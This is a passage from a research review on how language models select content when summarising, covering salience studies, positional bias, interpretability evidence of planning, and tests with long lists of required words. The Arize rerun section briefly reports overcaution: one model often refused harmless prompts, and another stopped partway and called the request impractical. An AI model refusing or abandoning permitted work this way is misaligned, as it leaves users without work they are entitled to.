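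Comparing models with human-written summaries avoids this mismatch. In *GUMsley*, Lin and Zeldes (2024) count an entity (a person, place, thing or idea in the text) as salient if a human summary of the document mentions it. Their collection has 213 English documents in 12 genres, from academic papers to video blogs, and about 7% of its 29,899 entities are salient. Annotators agreed almost perfectly on whether a summary mentioned an entity, but this agreement doesn't cover whether the summary should have mentioned it.

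Lin and Zeldes tested GPT-4 on 24 of the documents. Without being told which entities to include, it mentioned 56% of the entities in the human summaries, and 47% of the entities it mentioned also appeared in those summaries, for an average F1 score of 0.50. When they had GPT-4 name the three most salient entities in each document and then told it to include them in the summary, the score was 0.49. When they instead supplied three entities from the human summary, the score rose to 0.59.

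Listing content first probably changed what GPT-4 selected without improving the selection overall. The list left the average unchanged, but F1 fell from 0.50 to 0.26 on speeches and rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on conversations. These shifts make it unlikely that the list simply contained what GPT-4 would have mentioned anyway. However, each figure rests on only about two documents, and a second run without a list would also have changed them somewhat. The same lists raised the score of CTRLSum, an older summariser designed to follow keywords, from 0.31 to 0.42, but its unaided selection was much weaker than GPT-4's.

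A single human summary is still an unreliable standard, and as *What makes an entity salient in discourse?* (2025) points out, a yes-or-no label cannot show that one entity matters more than another. In *GUM-SAGE*, Lin and Zeldes (2025) therefore collected five one-sentence summaries of each document and scored every entity from 0 to 5 by the number of summaries that mentioned it. In most of the collection, four of the five summaries came from language models. About 14% of the entities appeared in at least one summary, but only 2% appeared in all five, so about 85% of the entities mentioned in any summary were missing from at least one other. When a model omits an item that one reference includes, other summaries will often have omitted it too.

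For individual documents in the same collection, GPT-4o's direct ratings of entities correlated at 0.23 with scores from human summaries, or 0.25 after it had seen three examples. Counting entity mentions in five model-written summaries instead raised the correlation to 0.38 when an existing program matched the entities in the summaries with those in the source, and to 0.54 with a matcher trained for the task.

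In *GUM-SAGE*, models came closer to human choices when writing than when rating, the reverse of the result with the 18 experts. In both cases, the closer match was between outputs of the same kind, ratings with ratings for the experts and summaries with summaries in *GUM-SAGE*. The *GUM-SAGE* comparison is also uneven, because the summaries came from several models, five summaries carry more information than one list, and the trained matcher also used the genre and each entity's position. None of these experiments compares one model's list with the same model's summary of the same document. The two probably differ, but it is unknown by how much, or which would serve a reader better.

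### The middle of long inputs

A model may also leave out a fact because of its position in the source. In the best-known pattern, called "lost in the middle", models use the beginning and end of a long input more than the middle. In *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in summaries by six older models, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. They traced pairs of words from the summaries back to the source and found that the models drew more heavily on the first fifth than human writers did. The first and last tenths of the text that fitted into a model's context window (the amount it can process at once) contributed most. People also favour the beginning in most of these datasets, partly because news stories open with the main point, so only the models' additional reliance on it is evidence of bias.

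A summary can leave out material from the middle of the input or report it incorrectly. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, tried to separate the two, because a summary that ignores a document also appears unfaithful to it. Summaries from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were often less faithful to documents in the middle of the input, so a fact from there may be more likely to come out wrong even when the model mentions it.

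*Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results on coverage. The researchers had nine models summarise 150 novels averaging 147,000 tokens, then matched each summary sentence to the chapters it described. They matched the novels' Wikipedia plot summaries to chapters in the same way. In the table, a position of 0 is the start of the novel and 1 is the end.

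| Writer | Length in tokens | Chapters skipped | Average position of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia editors | 990 | 22% | 0.54 |
| GPT 5.4 | 1,187 | 17% | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 696 | 24% | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 451 | 29% | 0.56 |
| Qwen 3.5 (9b) | 591 | 45% | 0.54 |

GPT 5.4 skipped fewer chapters than the human editors, though its summaries were also longer. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the editors with about 30% less text. The models' figures probably understate what they can do when given the full text of a novel, because half of the prompts gave only its title and author. Overall, the models skipped 27% of chapters with the full text and 42% without it.

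Language models still favour the ending when they summarise novels. Human summaries drew on all parts of the novels fairly evenly, while GPT 5.4's drew clearly more on the last part. This tendency was stronger when models received the full text, so it does not come from half-remembered plots. It is less clear whether it is a fault, since the ending of a novel resolves the plot and a reader may well want more of it. The program that Hicke and colleagues used to match summaries to the novels also makes errors, with an F1 score of 80 out of 100 against human annotators.

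Other recent tests also find small or inconsistent effects of input position. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) reports that changing the order of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles typically changed the ROUGE-1 score of a joint summary by less than 0.02, but ROUGE could easily miss a change in which facts the summary mentions. Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs*, gave models four videos at a time and asked for a summary of each. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, coverage of the middle two videos differed from coverage of the outer two by no more than about two percentage points, in either direction. However, the models could not skip a video, because each one required its own summary.

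Models still do worse on some tasks when the relevant material is in the middle of the context. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested models on reasoning problems hidden among other material. Newer models lost less accuracy in the middle when the surrounding problems came with solutions, but all four still did worse there when the surrounding text contained only questions. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), however, reports no middle effect when Claude had to look up exact facts about drugs, even with its context window almost full. Summarising is not much like either task, because nobody tells the model which fact to look for.

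*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues mathematically that the weakness comes from the transformer design and exists before any training. In a small Qwen model, the first hundred training steps did not remove it. If the argument is right, later training must be compensating for it in models like GPT 5.4, and may do so better for some tasks than others.

A model must leave out most of its input, even if it reads every part equally well. *Gavel* (2026) compares summaries that GPT-5 and other models wrote for 100 legal cases with checklists of key information that people drew from existing case summaries. The models were more likely to omit a checklist item than to invent one.

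## Whether content is chosen before it is written: evidence from inside models

A model that selects content implicitly may choose each fact only as it writes it, or it may choose the facts early, hold that choice in its internal activity, and write from it. Models choose fairly similar content from run to run, but this fits both accounts, since a model that chooses as it writes will also repeat itself if it reacts to the same source in the same way at every step. The difference matters when a model is guided by an external list of facts, because the list would have to replace the model's internal plan if it has one, and would otherwise supply a plan it lacks.

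### Predicting a response from its prompt

As a transformer processes text, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token, called a hidden state. The hidden state at the last token of the prompt exists before the model has written a word, so researchers look there for signs of what is coming. The usual method, probing, has four steps:

1. Give the model many prompts and save the hidden state at a chosen token and layer.
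2. Let the model finish each response, and label the response with the property of interest, such as which animal appears in a story.
3. Train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the hidden state alone.
4. Test the probe on new prompts and compare it with guessing.

The simplest probe computes probabilities from the hidden state *h* as softmax(*Wh* + *b*). Training the probe means learning the matrix *W* and the vector *b* while leaving the language model unchanged.

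Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, used slightly larger probes on eight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. From the prompt alone, they predicted six properties of the whole response, including its length, the number of steps in a maths solution and the answer the model would give after explaining itself. In the task closest to content selection, the model received the first sentence of a story and had to add one sentence that introduced a new animal. The probe predicted which of four classes the animal would belong to, with accuracy clearly better than chance. Accuracy was high at the start of the response, fell in the middle and rose again shortly before the animal appeared. Dong and colleagues read this as an early plan followed by more local writing. However, they trained the probes on hidden states from the prompt, so the dip may only mean that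 the probes work less well on later states.

A bigger problem is that the hidden state also encodes the prompt. If a story opens beside a pond, a probe could guess that a frog will appear whether or not the model has chosen one. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found a clear case of this with length. Their probes predicted the length of a model's reasoning well on two tasks where longer inputs need longer reasoning, but poorly on a task where the length depended on the route between two points in a graph. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the extreme example of a model that only prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead even though the model does no planning.

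An earlier study, *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024), separated two explanations for this kind of foresight. In pre-caching, a model computes something at one token because it will help with a later one. With "breadcrumbs", whatever helps with the next token happens to help with later tokens too. The researchers used "myopic" training, which removes the incentive to prepare for later tokens. They concluded that models the size of GPT-2 do little pre-caching in ordinary language, but that larger models do a noticeable amount. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs explanation for the newer Gemma 2. The features with the strongest signs of pre-caching contributed less to predictions up to five tokens ahead than features that directly helped predict the next token.

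### Planning a rhyme

To find out whether a model uses the information in a hidden state, researchers change the state and see whether the text changes. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, copy a hidden state from the second run into the first, and let the first run continue. If the text shifts towards what the second prompt would have produced, the model was using that state. In steering, they instead add a vector to the state, often the difference between the average states for two kinds of prompt.

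Hanna and Ameisen count a model's internal representation of a word as planning only if it both causes the model to produce that word later (forward planning) and shapes the words in between so that they lead up to that word (backward planning). Forward planning matters more for content selection, because a report can mention a diagnosis without any build-up.

The best-known intervention is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To see how the model produced this line, they built a second network that approximates the model using 30 million features, many of which stand for a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active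 at the line break, before the second line began. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like" in the middle of the line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they suppressed both words and added "green", the ending changed only if they intervened at the line break.

They then injected the "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. In another poem, injecting "rabbit" produced a line that ended in "hare", so the feature seems to represent a meaning as well as a particular word.

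This is good evidence that a model can write towards a word it has not yet produced, but weaker evidence about how often models do so. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model does not always plan. They also report that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they describe are the successes.

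### The same test on open models

Other researchers can't repeat the Haiku experiment because Anthropic does not release the model's weights. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler version on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states for first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and steered the models with the difference. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. The words before the rhyme also changed. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards "-ight" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

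Maar and colleagues also removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model regenerate that word. It produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must have made that rhyme more likely. They conclude that implicit planning is universal among these models.

That conclusion depends partly on where they intervened. The last word of the first line, which the model has to rhyme with, was the only position where steering worked in every model. Changing the hidden state there may do little more than change which word the model tries to rhyme with. The line break is a better place to look for a plan, and steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

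Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used probing and patching on the same task. Their probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest models of all three families they tested. For the patching test, they replaced the hidden states at every layer with those from a line that had a different rhyme. The table gives the share of second lines that switched to the other rhyme:

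| Model | Patch at the word to rhyme with | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

The Qwen and Llama models represent the rhyme at the line break, but that representation has almost no influence on the output. Instead, the models go back to the rhyme word when they need it. A researcher using only probes would have concluded that they plan the rhyme. Size alone does not explain the difference from Gemma 3 27B, because the Llama model is much larger. In Gemma, Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads (components that move information between tokens), which copy the rhyme to the line break. The percentages rest on only five pairs of prompts, but a larger steering experiment gave the same pattern.

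Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters and found planning over very short distances. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to anticipate "accountant" to write "an" rather than "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the smallest models always wrote "a". Suppressing the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely, so the model's choice of article depended on that noun.

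The models showed less sign of planning in couplets. Steering could change the final rhyme in the larger models, but the line written under steering did not suit the new rhyme any better than the original line did. With steering still on, the models reached the new rhyme about equally often from either line. In most couplets, the rhyme had an effect only towards the end of the second line. In a few, the models had features that prepared a short phrase, such as "in the night".

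This kind of short-range preparation might be enough to pass Maar and colleagues' test, which removed only the last word and had the model fill it in. Both results would then fit models that plan a phrase but seldom a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may be partly responsible, since training supplies the correct "an" even when the model did not anticipate the noun.

### Longer texts

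Planning a rhyme requires looking at most one line ahead, while a report may run to many paragraphs. In ordinary prose, foresight about exact words fades quickly. In Ma and Rui's probes on general text, predictions eight tokens ahead were no better than guesses based on word frequencies. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the range depends on the task. For text generated from an artificial grammar, the model's computation before it began writing was related mainly to the next few tokens, but for path-finding problems it was also related to much later tokens.

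Xu and colleagues probed models during step-by-step reasoning on 12 tasks and described their planning as "myopic". In one task, a model had to work out whether a digit occurred an even or odd number of times. The probe's probability for the correct answer stayed near 0.5 until the model had counted the last digit, when it jumped to 0.97. On common-sense questions, an early hidden state gave some indication of the answer, but the probe was less accurate than the model was when it answered without reasoning first. These results are weak evidence about summarisation, because a summariser receives every fact at the start.

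*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying content selection. Four models each wrote 500 stories in response to the prompt "Write a long story". A language model then marked 23,355 important events and classified each by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. Probes applied at the end of each event beat the base rate at predicting the types of later events, up to at least four events ahead in every model.

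Jung and colleagues also trained predictors that were given only the text of the story so far, which helps to distinguish a plan from a good guess. The scores below are average precision for predicting the next event, where 1 is perfect and a constant guess scores the base rate.

| Model | Base rate | Best main text-only predictor | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
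| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The text alone accounted for more than half of the improvement over the base rate. From the second event onwards, predictions from hidden states did not reliably outperform both text predictors. A story about a quarrel is likely to include more changes in relationships even if the model has not planned them.

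Steering changed what happened in OLMo's stories. Pushing the hidden states towards relationship events raised their share by 17 percentage points, and pushing the other way lowered it by 24. But the researchers pushed at every token, so they may have changed a general tendency rather than a plan. In Gemma, whose hidden states predicted events best, strong steering in either direction reduced relationship events and often ruined the text.

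### Models that need not write from left to right

Masked diffusion models make the order of some choices visible. Such a model starts with a row of blanks. At each step it predicts a token for every blank, keeps the prediction with the highest confidence and leaves the others blank, until the row is full. It can therefore choose a name in the middle of a sentence before any of the words around it.

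Wang, Devasier and Li (2026), in *What Gets Unmasked First?*, recorded the order in which two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, fixed words and punctuation while turning small sets of facts into text. On a scale from 0 (first step) to 1 (last step), LLaDA fixed entity names at 0.39 on average, words for the relations between them at 0.60 and punctuation at 0.63. For Llama 3.3, which writes from left to right, the figures were 0.47, 0.51 and 0.61. Dream also started with entities.

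The task involves no content selection, because the text is supposed to state every fact in the input, even though this order looks like content selection followed by surface realization. The names are probably among the easiest tokens to predict with confidence, since they also appear in the input, so the order may reflect ease of prediction more than importance.

After fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), LLaDA began to place full stops and end markers early. The share of content words that it fixed before the first full stop fell from 60.9% to 17.8%. This change is more relevant to missing content because an early end marker sets the length of the text, and the model must then drop facts that do not fit or pad the remaining space. An omission in an autoregressive model has no such identifiable cause.

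To keep LLaDA from choosing full stops and end markers too early in decoding, Wang and colleagues multiplied its confidence in them by a number below one, which required no retraining. With a factor of 0.5, BLEU rose from 44.3 to 53.7 in their main results, although another comparison in the same paper gives only 47.2 for what appears to be the same setting. Settling content before length seems to have helped LLaDA, but they tested the correction on no other model and ran each experiment once.

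### From one rhyme to thirty facts

Choosing one rhyme from 32 equally likely candidates takes five bits of information. Choosing 30 facts from a record of 500 takes about 160 bits if every selection is equally likely:

$$\log_2 \binom{500}{30} \approx 160$$

Selecting the content of a real document involves less information than choosing each fact independently, because some facts are obvious choices and others go together, but it still involves much more than choosing a single word. Evidence that Haiku maintains a representation of "rabbit" for one line is therefore weak evidence about whether a model has chosen the content of a discharge summary before writing its first sentence.

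The negative results also leave open whether models choose content before writing it. Gemma 3 27B stores a rhyme at a single token, the line break, but a model could spread its content selection across many tokens. The hidden states for the source remain available throughout the writing, so the model could encode whether each fact is important at that fact's own tokens and use this information later. Probes at the end of a line or an event could easily miss it.

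None of these studies directly tested whether a model chooses content before writing. Such a test would probe the model's hidden states for each source fact before writing begins, and predict whether the summary will mention that fact. The probe would have to outperform a classifier given only the source text, since almost any classifier could predict that a summary will mention a confirmed sepsis diagnosis. Researchers would then alter the hidden state for one fact and check whether only that fact disappears from the summary.

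## Tests with lists of required words

A user can give a model a list of content to include and check how much of it appears in the text, whether or not the model selects content internally before writing. The check is simplest when the list consists of single words, because a program can search the text for each one. Such lists give the cleanest measure of adherence recall, but they do not measure precision, since the model may add other content.

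### Up to twenty words

In *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked five models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4, to write a short text containing between 3 and 20 given words. A text counted as a success only if it contained every word. GPT-3.5 succeeded on 98% of three-word lists but only 13% of 15-word lists. GPT-4's success rate fell more slowly as the lists grew.

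A word's position in the list also affected how often models included it. Li and colleagues shuffled 100 lists of each length and compared inclusion rates for each position. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B included words near the start more often, while Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B included words near the end more often. Changing the temperature and similar settings made almost no difference, and scores for lists of ten words stayed within about four percentage points.

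GPT-4 included 92% of ordinary required words but only 58% of compound words such as "jellyfish", because it often split them in two.

In the test closest to real writing, models had to write recipes that used every ingredient on a list. They usually began with a sentence that named the dish and a few ingredients. When the list was long, they tended to leave out the ingredients that this sentence had not mentioned. Llama 2 13B used all the ingredients in 89% of recipes when the list had five, but only 17% when it had 15. Li and colleagues attribute many of the omissions to the opening sentence. This is plausible for a model that writes from left to right, though they did not test it by changing the opening.

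### Five hundred words in a business report

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) introduced a much larger test, IFScale, in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* They collected 500 business terms from the annual reports of American companies, removing near-synonyms and preferring words that were hard for a small model to produce. Each prompt asked for a professional business report and listed between 10 and 500 of the words, with a separate instruction to include each exact word. A program then searched the report for them. Twenty models from seven providers wrote five reports for each list length.

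A bare list of the required words would pass the search, so the researchers had the program retry any response that was mostly a list or a refusal, or that another language model judged incoherent.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included about 68% of the words when the list had 500. The table gives scores for six of the models and, in brackets, the average number of words each one included.

| Model | Shape of decline | 50 words | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words |
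|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Threshold | 99.6% (50) | 98.4% (98) | 84.8% (212) | 68.9% (345) |
| o3, high effort | Threshold | 99.6% (50) | 98.2% (98) | 97.8% (245) | 62.8% (314) |
| GPT-4.1 | Linear | 98.8% (49) | 95.4% (95) | 74.0% (185) | 48.9% (245) |
| GPT-4o | Exponential | 82.8% (41) | 49.0% (49) | 22.2% (56) | 15.4% (77) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Exponential | 78.0% (39) | 43.4% (43) | 16.6% (42) | 8.5% (43) |
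| Llama 4 Scout | Exponential | 54.4% (27) | 27.2% (27) | 9.3% (23) | 6.7% (34) |

Jaroslawicz and colleagues distinguish three ways that scores decline as the lists get longer. With threshold decay, the score stays nearly perfect up to about 150 words or more and then falls quickly. With linear decay, it falls steadily. With exponential decay, it drops steeply even on short lists and then levels off.

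The numbers in brackets suggest that the weakest models include a roughly fixed number of words, however long the list is. Claude 3.5 Haiku included about 40 words whether the list had 50 or 500, and Llama 4 Scout included about 30. Haiku also took about as long to respond to the longest lists as to the shorter ones, so it probably wrote a report of its usual length and included as many of the listed words as it could. When a list has more words than a model will use, the model again selects content implicitly, this time from the list.

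Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 are reasoning models, so they write out their working before they answer and could use it to plan the report or check off the list. But reasoning did not always help. Grok 3 scored 61.9% with 500 required words without reasoning, almost the same as o3, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower with reasoning (39.9%) than without (42.9%).

Averages can also hide large differences between reports. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 27.7% at 500 words, with a standard deviation of 40.4 points over five runs. One perfect report and four that each contained about a tenth of the words would produce those figures.

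Longer lists made the reports much less coherent only for o3 and o4-mini, according to ratings by another language model. Given a list of 500 required words, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so about every third word would have had to come from the list for the report to include them all.

### Which words go missing

To measure the effect of order, Jaroslawicz and colleagues divided the error rate for the last third of the list by the error rate for the first third. A ratio of 1 means order made no difference. For nearly all models, the ratio peaked at around 150 to 200 words and then fell to between about 1 and 1.5 on the longest lists. They conclude that models follow early instructions more reliably than later ones when a list starts to become too long for them, and that errors spread more evenly as the list grows further.

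That fall occurs partly because a model that misses nearly every word can't have a much higher error rate at the end of the list than at the start. Llama 4 Scout missed 93% of the words on the longest list, with a ratio of 1.05. If its error rate for the middle third was halfway between the other two, it included about 9% of the early words and 4% of the late ones, so an early word was still about twice as likely to appear.

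Putting the most important items first therefore makes sense with these models, but it isn't a general rule. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five models up to 20 requirements for marketing emails, memos and similar texts, and again found that some models favoured early items and others late ones.

Most of the errors in IFScale were omissions. The program also recorded when a model used a different form of the word, such as "accountable" for "accountability", which would often convey the same content. At 500 words, o3 omitted about six words for every one it altered, and Llama 4 Scout omitted 35. Accepting the altered forms would raise o3's score only from 62.8% to about 68%.

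### The 2026 rerun

These scores are now out of date. Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems, reran IFScale in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Arize first repeated the original test on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The new scores were within three percentage points of the old ones on short lists and within about ten on lists of 500 words, so the two sets of results are roughly comparable.

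Newer models included all 500 words. Arize had to expand the vocabulary to 10,000 words before it found their limits:

| Model | Words included from longer lists | Other failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip at 4,000 | On very long lists, sometimes stopped partway and explained that the request was impractical |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Very high up to 5,000 words | Beyond that, often used its whole output budget on reasoning and wrote little or no report |
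| Claude Opus 4.7 | About half at 5,000 words | Often refused the prompt |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Began to miss words at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000 | None described |

Arize attributes Claude's refusals to a safety filter that reacted to combinations of harmless words. Arize removed suspicious words from the vocabulary and retried many of the prompts, so Claude's score covers only the attempts that produced a report. The other results come from few runs, since the whole project made 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek V4 Pro.

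These limits are far above what a summary needs. A content plan with 30 or even 100 items is well within the range where all four models scored close to 100%, and developers have since released newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. If a current model omits part of such a plan, the list's length is probably not the reason.

Arize concludes that prompts can now contain thousands of detailed instructions, although it acknowledges that including required words is only a proxy for following other kinds of instructions. Tests with mixed instructions give much lower scores. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) combined up to 20 rules about format, length, wording and structure. With one rule, three models followed it about 96% of the time. With 20 rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%.

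Some of those failures were unavoidable because the researchers combined rules at random, and 15 of the 231 possible pairs contradict each other, such as a maximum of 50 words and a minimum of 150. But models also broke compatible rules together more often than their separate failure rates would predict. When rules were combined, models followed those about wording most reliably, so required words are probably among the easiest instructions to combine with others. A good score on them is therefore weak evidence that a model can follow a plan that also fixes the order, length and emphasis of a text.

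### Including every item

A score of 99% on 5,000 words still leaves out about 50. Whether that matters depends on the list. A business report can lose a few terms, but a hospital summary that omits one allergy may be dangerous. If a model includes each item with probability *p* and its misses are independent, the probability that it includes all *n* items is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. For 100 items at 99% each, this is

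$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

A model that includes 99% of the items will therefore leave out at least one item in nearly two thirds of its texts. To produce a complete text 95% of the time, it would have to include each item with a probability of about 99.95%.

Real misses may not be independent. If they are concentrated in a few bad texts, as they may have been for Llama 4 Maverick, more of the other texts will be complete. However, the formula fits at least one set of results well. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, built a test called ManyIFEval by adding one to ten compatible instructions to the same 216 writing tasks. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports that when GPT-4o was given ten instructions, it followed each one 85% of the time and all ten in 21% of its texts. If its misses were independent, it would have followed all ten in 0.85<sup>10</sup>,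 or 20%, of its texts.

All-or-nothing scores can make a model look worse than it is. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 and four other models up to 160 rules at once, including required words, forbidden words, paragraph counts and exact opening phrases. With 80 or more rules, no model produced a perfect response, whether the rules were written as a bulleted list, plain lines, prose or a table. This is compatible with Arize's results, because Eliav's rules were more varied and a model that always breaks one rule scores zero.

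### Judges that miss the failures

A program can check whether a word appears, but it can't easily check whether a text reports a fact that could be worded in many ways. Researchers often ask another language model to judge this instead. ManyIFEval shows how far such a judge can be wrong, because a program could check every one of its instructions. Harada and colleagues compared the program's results with GPT-4o's judgements of whether a text had followed all its instructions:

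| Number of instructions | Program | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.574 | 0.815 |
| 10 | 0.213 | 0.657 |

With ten instructions, the judge made success look three times as common as it was. Even if it recognised every text that had really succeeded, it must also have passed 56% of the texts that had failed:

$$\frac{0.657 - 0.213}{1 - 0.213} \approx 0.56$$

The same calculation for five instructions gives 57%. The judge may have been about equally lenient in both cases, with scores more inflated for ten instructions because there were more failures for it to miss. A test that relies on such a judge would therefore greatly understate the decline with longer lists. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer judge would probably do better.

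### How many rules a model can hold

Kutomanov objects that tests like IFScale mix two difficulties. A longer list gives the model more words to remember and also makes a coherent report harder to write, because all the words have to fit into the same text. A lower score on a longer list could come from either difficulty.

To separate them, Kutomanov removed the need for coherence. The model receives a meaningless string of common nouns and a list of rules such as "lake -> stone", and must copy the string while making every replacement. Each rule applies to a different word, so following one does not make another harder to follow, and a program can determine the correct word at each position. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, received 2,958 of these tasks, containing 642,430 replacements in total.

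Kutomanov estimates GPT-4o mini's capacity at about 37 or 38 rules for 95% correct replacements, or 18 or 19 when every word in the text has to change. The calculation starts from the log-odds of a correct replacement under the easiest conditions, then subtracts a penalty for each rule on the list until the total reaches the level for 95%. But not all of those penalties apply to a single replacement. By the same fitted equations, the model would still make almost every replacement correctly with 37 rules at the start of a short text. The capacity is therefore better understood as an index for comparing models than as the list length at which 5% of replacements go wrong, and so far Kutomanov has measured only one model.

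A rule's position among the first eight made almost no difference to the odds of a correct replacement, but the odds for rules 65 to 128 were only about a third of those for the first rule. Doubling the number of rules, with everything else equal, reduced the odds by about a third. A word's position in the answer had a much larger effect. Beyond the early part of the answer, the odds fell by a factor of about 14 each time the distance from the start doubled. In about a third of the tasks, the model skipped lines or stopped early. How often this happened depended on the length of the text and the share of words to replace, but not on the number of rules.

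### The right fact in the right place

A content plan usually specifies what to include and where. *LongGenbench* (Wu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) tests this with very long texts, such as a year-long diary or a description of every floor of a skyscraper. Each prompt has seven requirements, each tying a fact to a particular part of the text, for example a birthday to the diary entry for 29 June.

*MemoryRewardBench* (2026) includes a prompt of this kind for a 100-floor skyscraper. The model must describe each floor in at least 150 words. Floor 41 must be a spa, floors 7 to 11 a research institute, and every fifteenth floor from 35 upwards (35, 50, 65, 80 and 95) must have a coffee shop. Wu and colleagues count a repeated requirement as met only if it is met every time, so the coffee shop must appear on all five floors.

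Models from 2024 did badly at this. In Kutomanov's account of the results, Qwen2-72B met only 24.0% of the requirements in texts designed to run to 16,000 tokens. The list had only seven items, so its length can't explain the low score. Adherence fell noticeably after about 4,000 tokens, which agrees with the position effect Kutomanov found in GPT-4o mini. In texts designed for 32,000 tokens, Qwen2-72B often failed to reach the relevant part. It wrote 66.2% of the parts, compared with 94.3% in the shorter version. About 45% of the long texts degenerated into repetition.

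Wu and colleagues also used a language model as a judge, but its verdicts matched human labels in all 300 cases they checked. The judge only had to decide whether one fact appeared in one short passage, which is much easier than checking ten instructions against a whole text. A summary of one or two pages is much shorter than the length at which these problems began, but they could affect a long report written in a single pass.

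### Forcing the words in

Software can also guarantee that required words appear by changing how it generates text, a method called constrained decoding. One version builds several texts at once and groups them by how many required words they contain. At each step, it extends the texts both with tokens to which the model assigns high probability and with required words, then keeps the most probable texts in each group. It accepts only finished texts that contain every required word.

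This takes a lot of computation. A list of 100 words needs 101 groups, from texts with none of the words to texts with all of them, so the program has to extend about a hundred texts at each step instead of one. Li and colleagues also mention complicated software, unstable text quality and the need for access to the model's token probabilities, which commercial services often restrict. The quality may suffer because the program sometimes inserts a word where the model gave it a low probability.

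Their own remedy uses only ordinary prompts. A program finds the words missing from the first text, the model writes a second text with those words, and then the model merges the two. With 15 ingredients, this raised the share of recipes that included every ingredient from 5% to 98% for Llama 2 7B and from 54% to 100% for GPT-3.5. The score measures only whether the ingredients appear, not the quality of the merged recipe. The approach would work for any list that a program can check reliably.

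### Words without the content

A text can contain a required word without conveying what the user meant by it. Li and colleagues give the example of a list with "courthouse", "build" and "attract", which should lead to a sentence about the justice system. A model instead wrote about a basketball player who held a tournament at a court built beside his house. The program would reject this sentence because it splits "courthouse", but if the list had contained "court" and "house" separately, the program would have counted both words as successes.

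IFScale can't detect false statements because its reports aren't based on a source document. For one list of 500 words, Grok 3 invented a company called TechNova Solutions that builds batteries in a gigafactory, invests in quantum computing and develops "a neural cortex interface for biotech applications". To summarise a real document, a model has to connect each listed item to what the source reports about it, which IFScale does not test.

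Exact matching also rejects correct content when the wording differs, such as when a report mentions "clients" and the list has "customer". Studies that give models lists of medical concepts therefore have to match by meaning, since "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing. Even then, an item can match while the statement about it is false, as with the caffeine in the BabyTalk example.

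## Summaries guided by entities, keywords and marked passages

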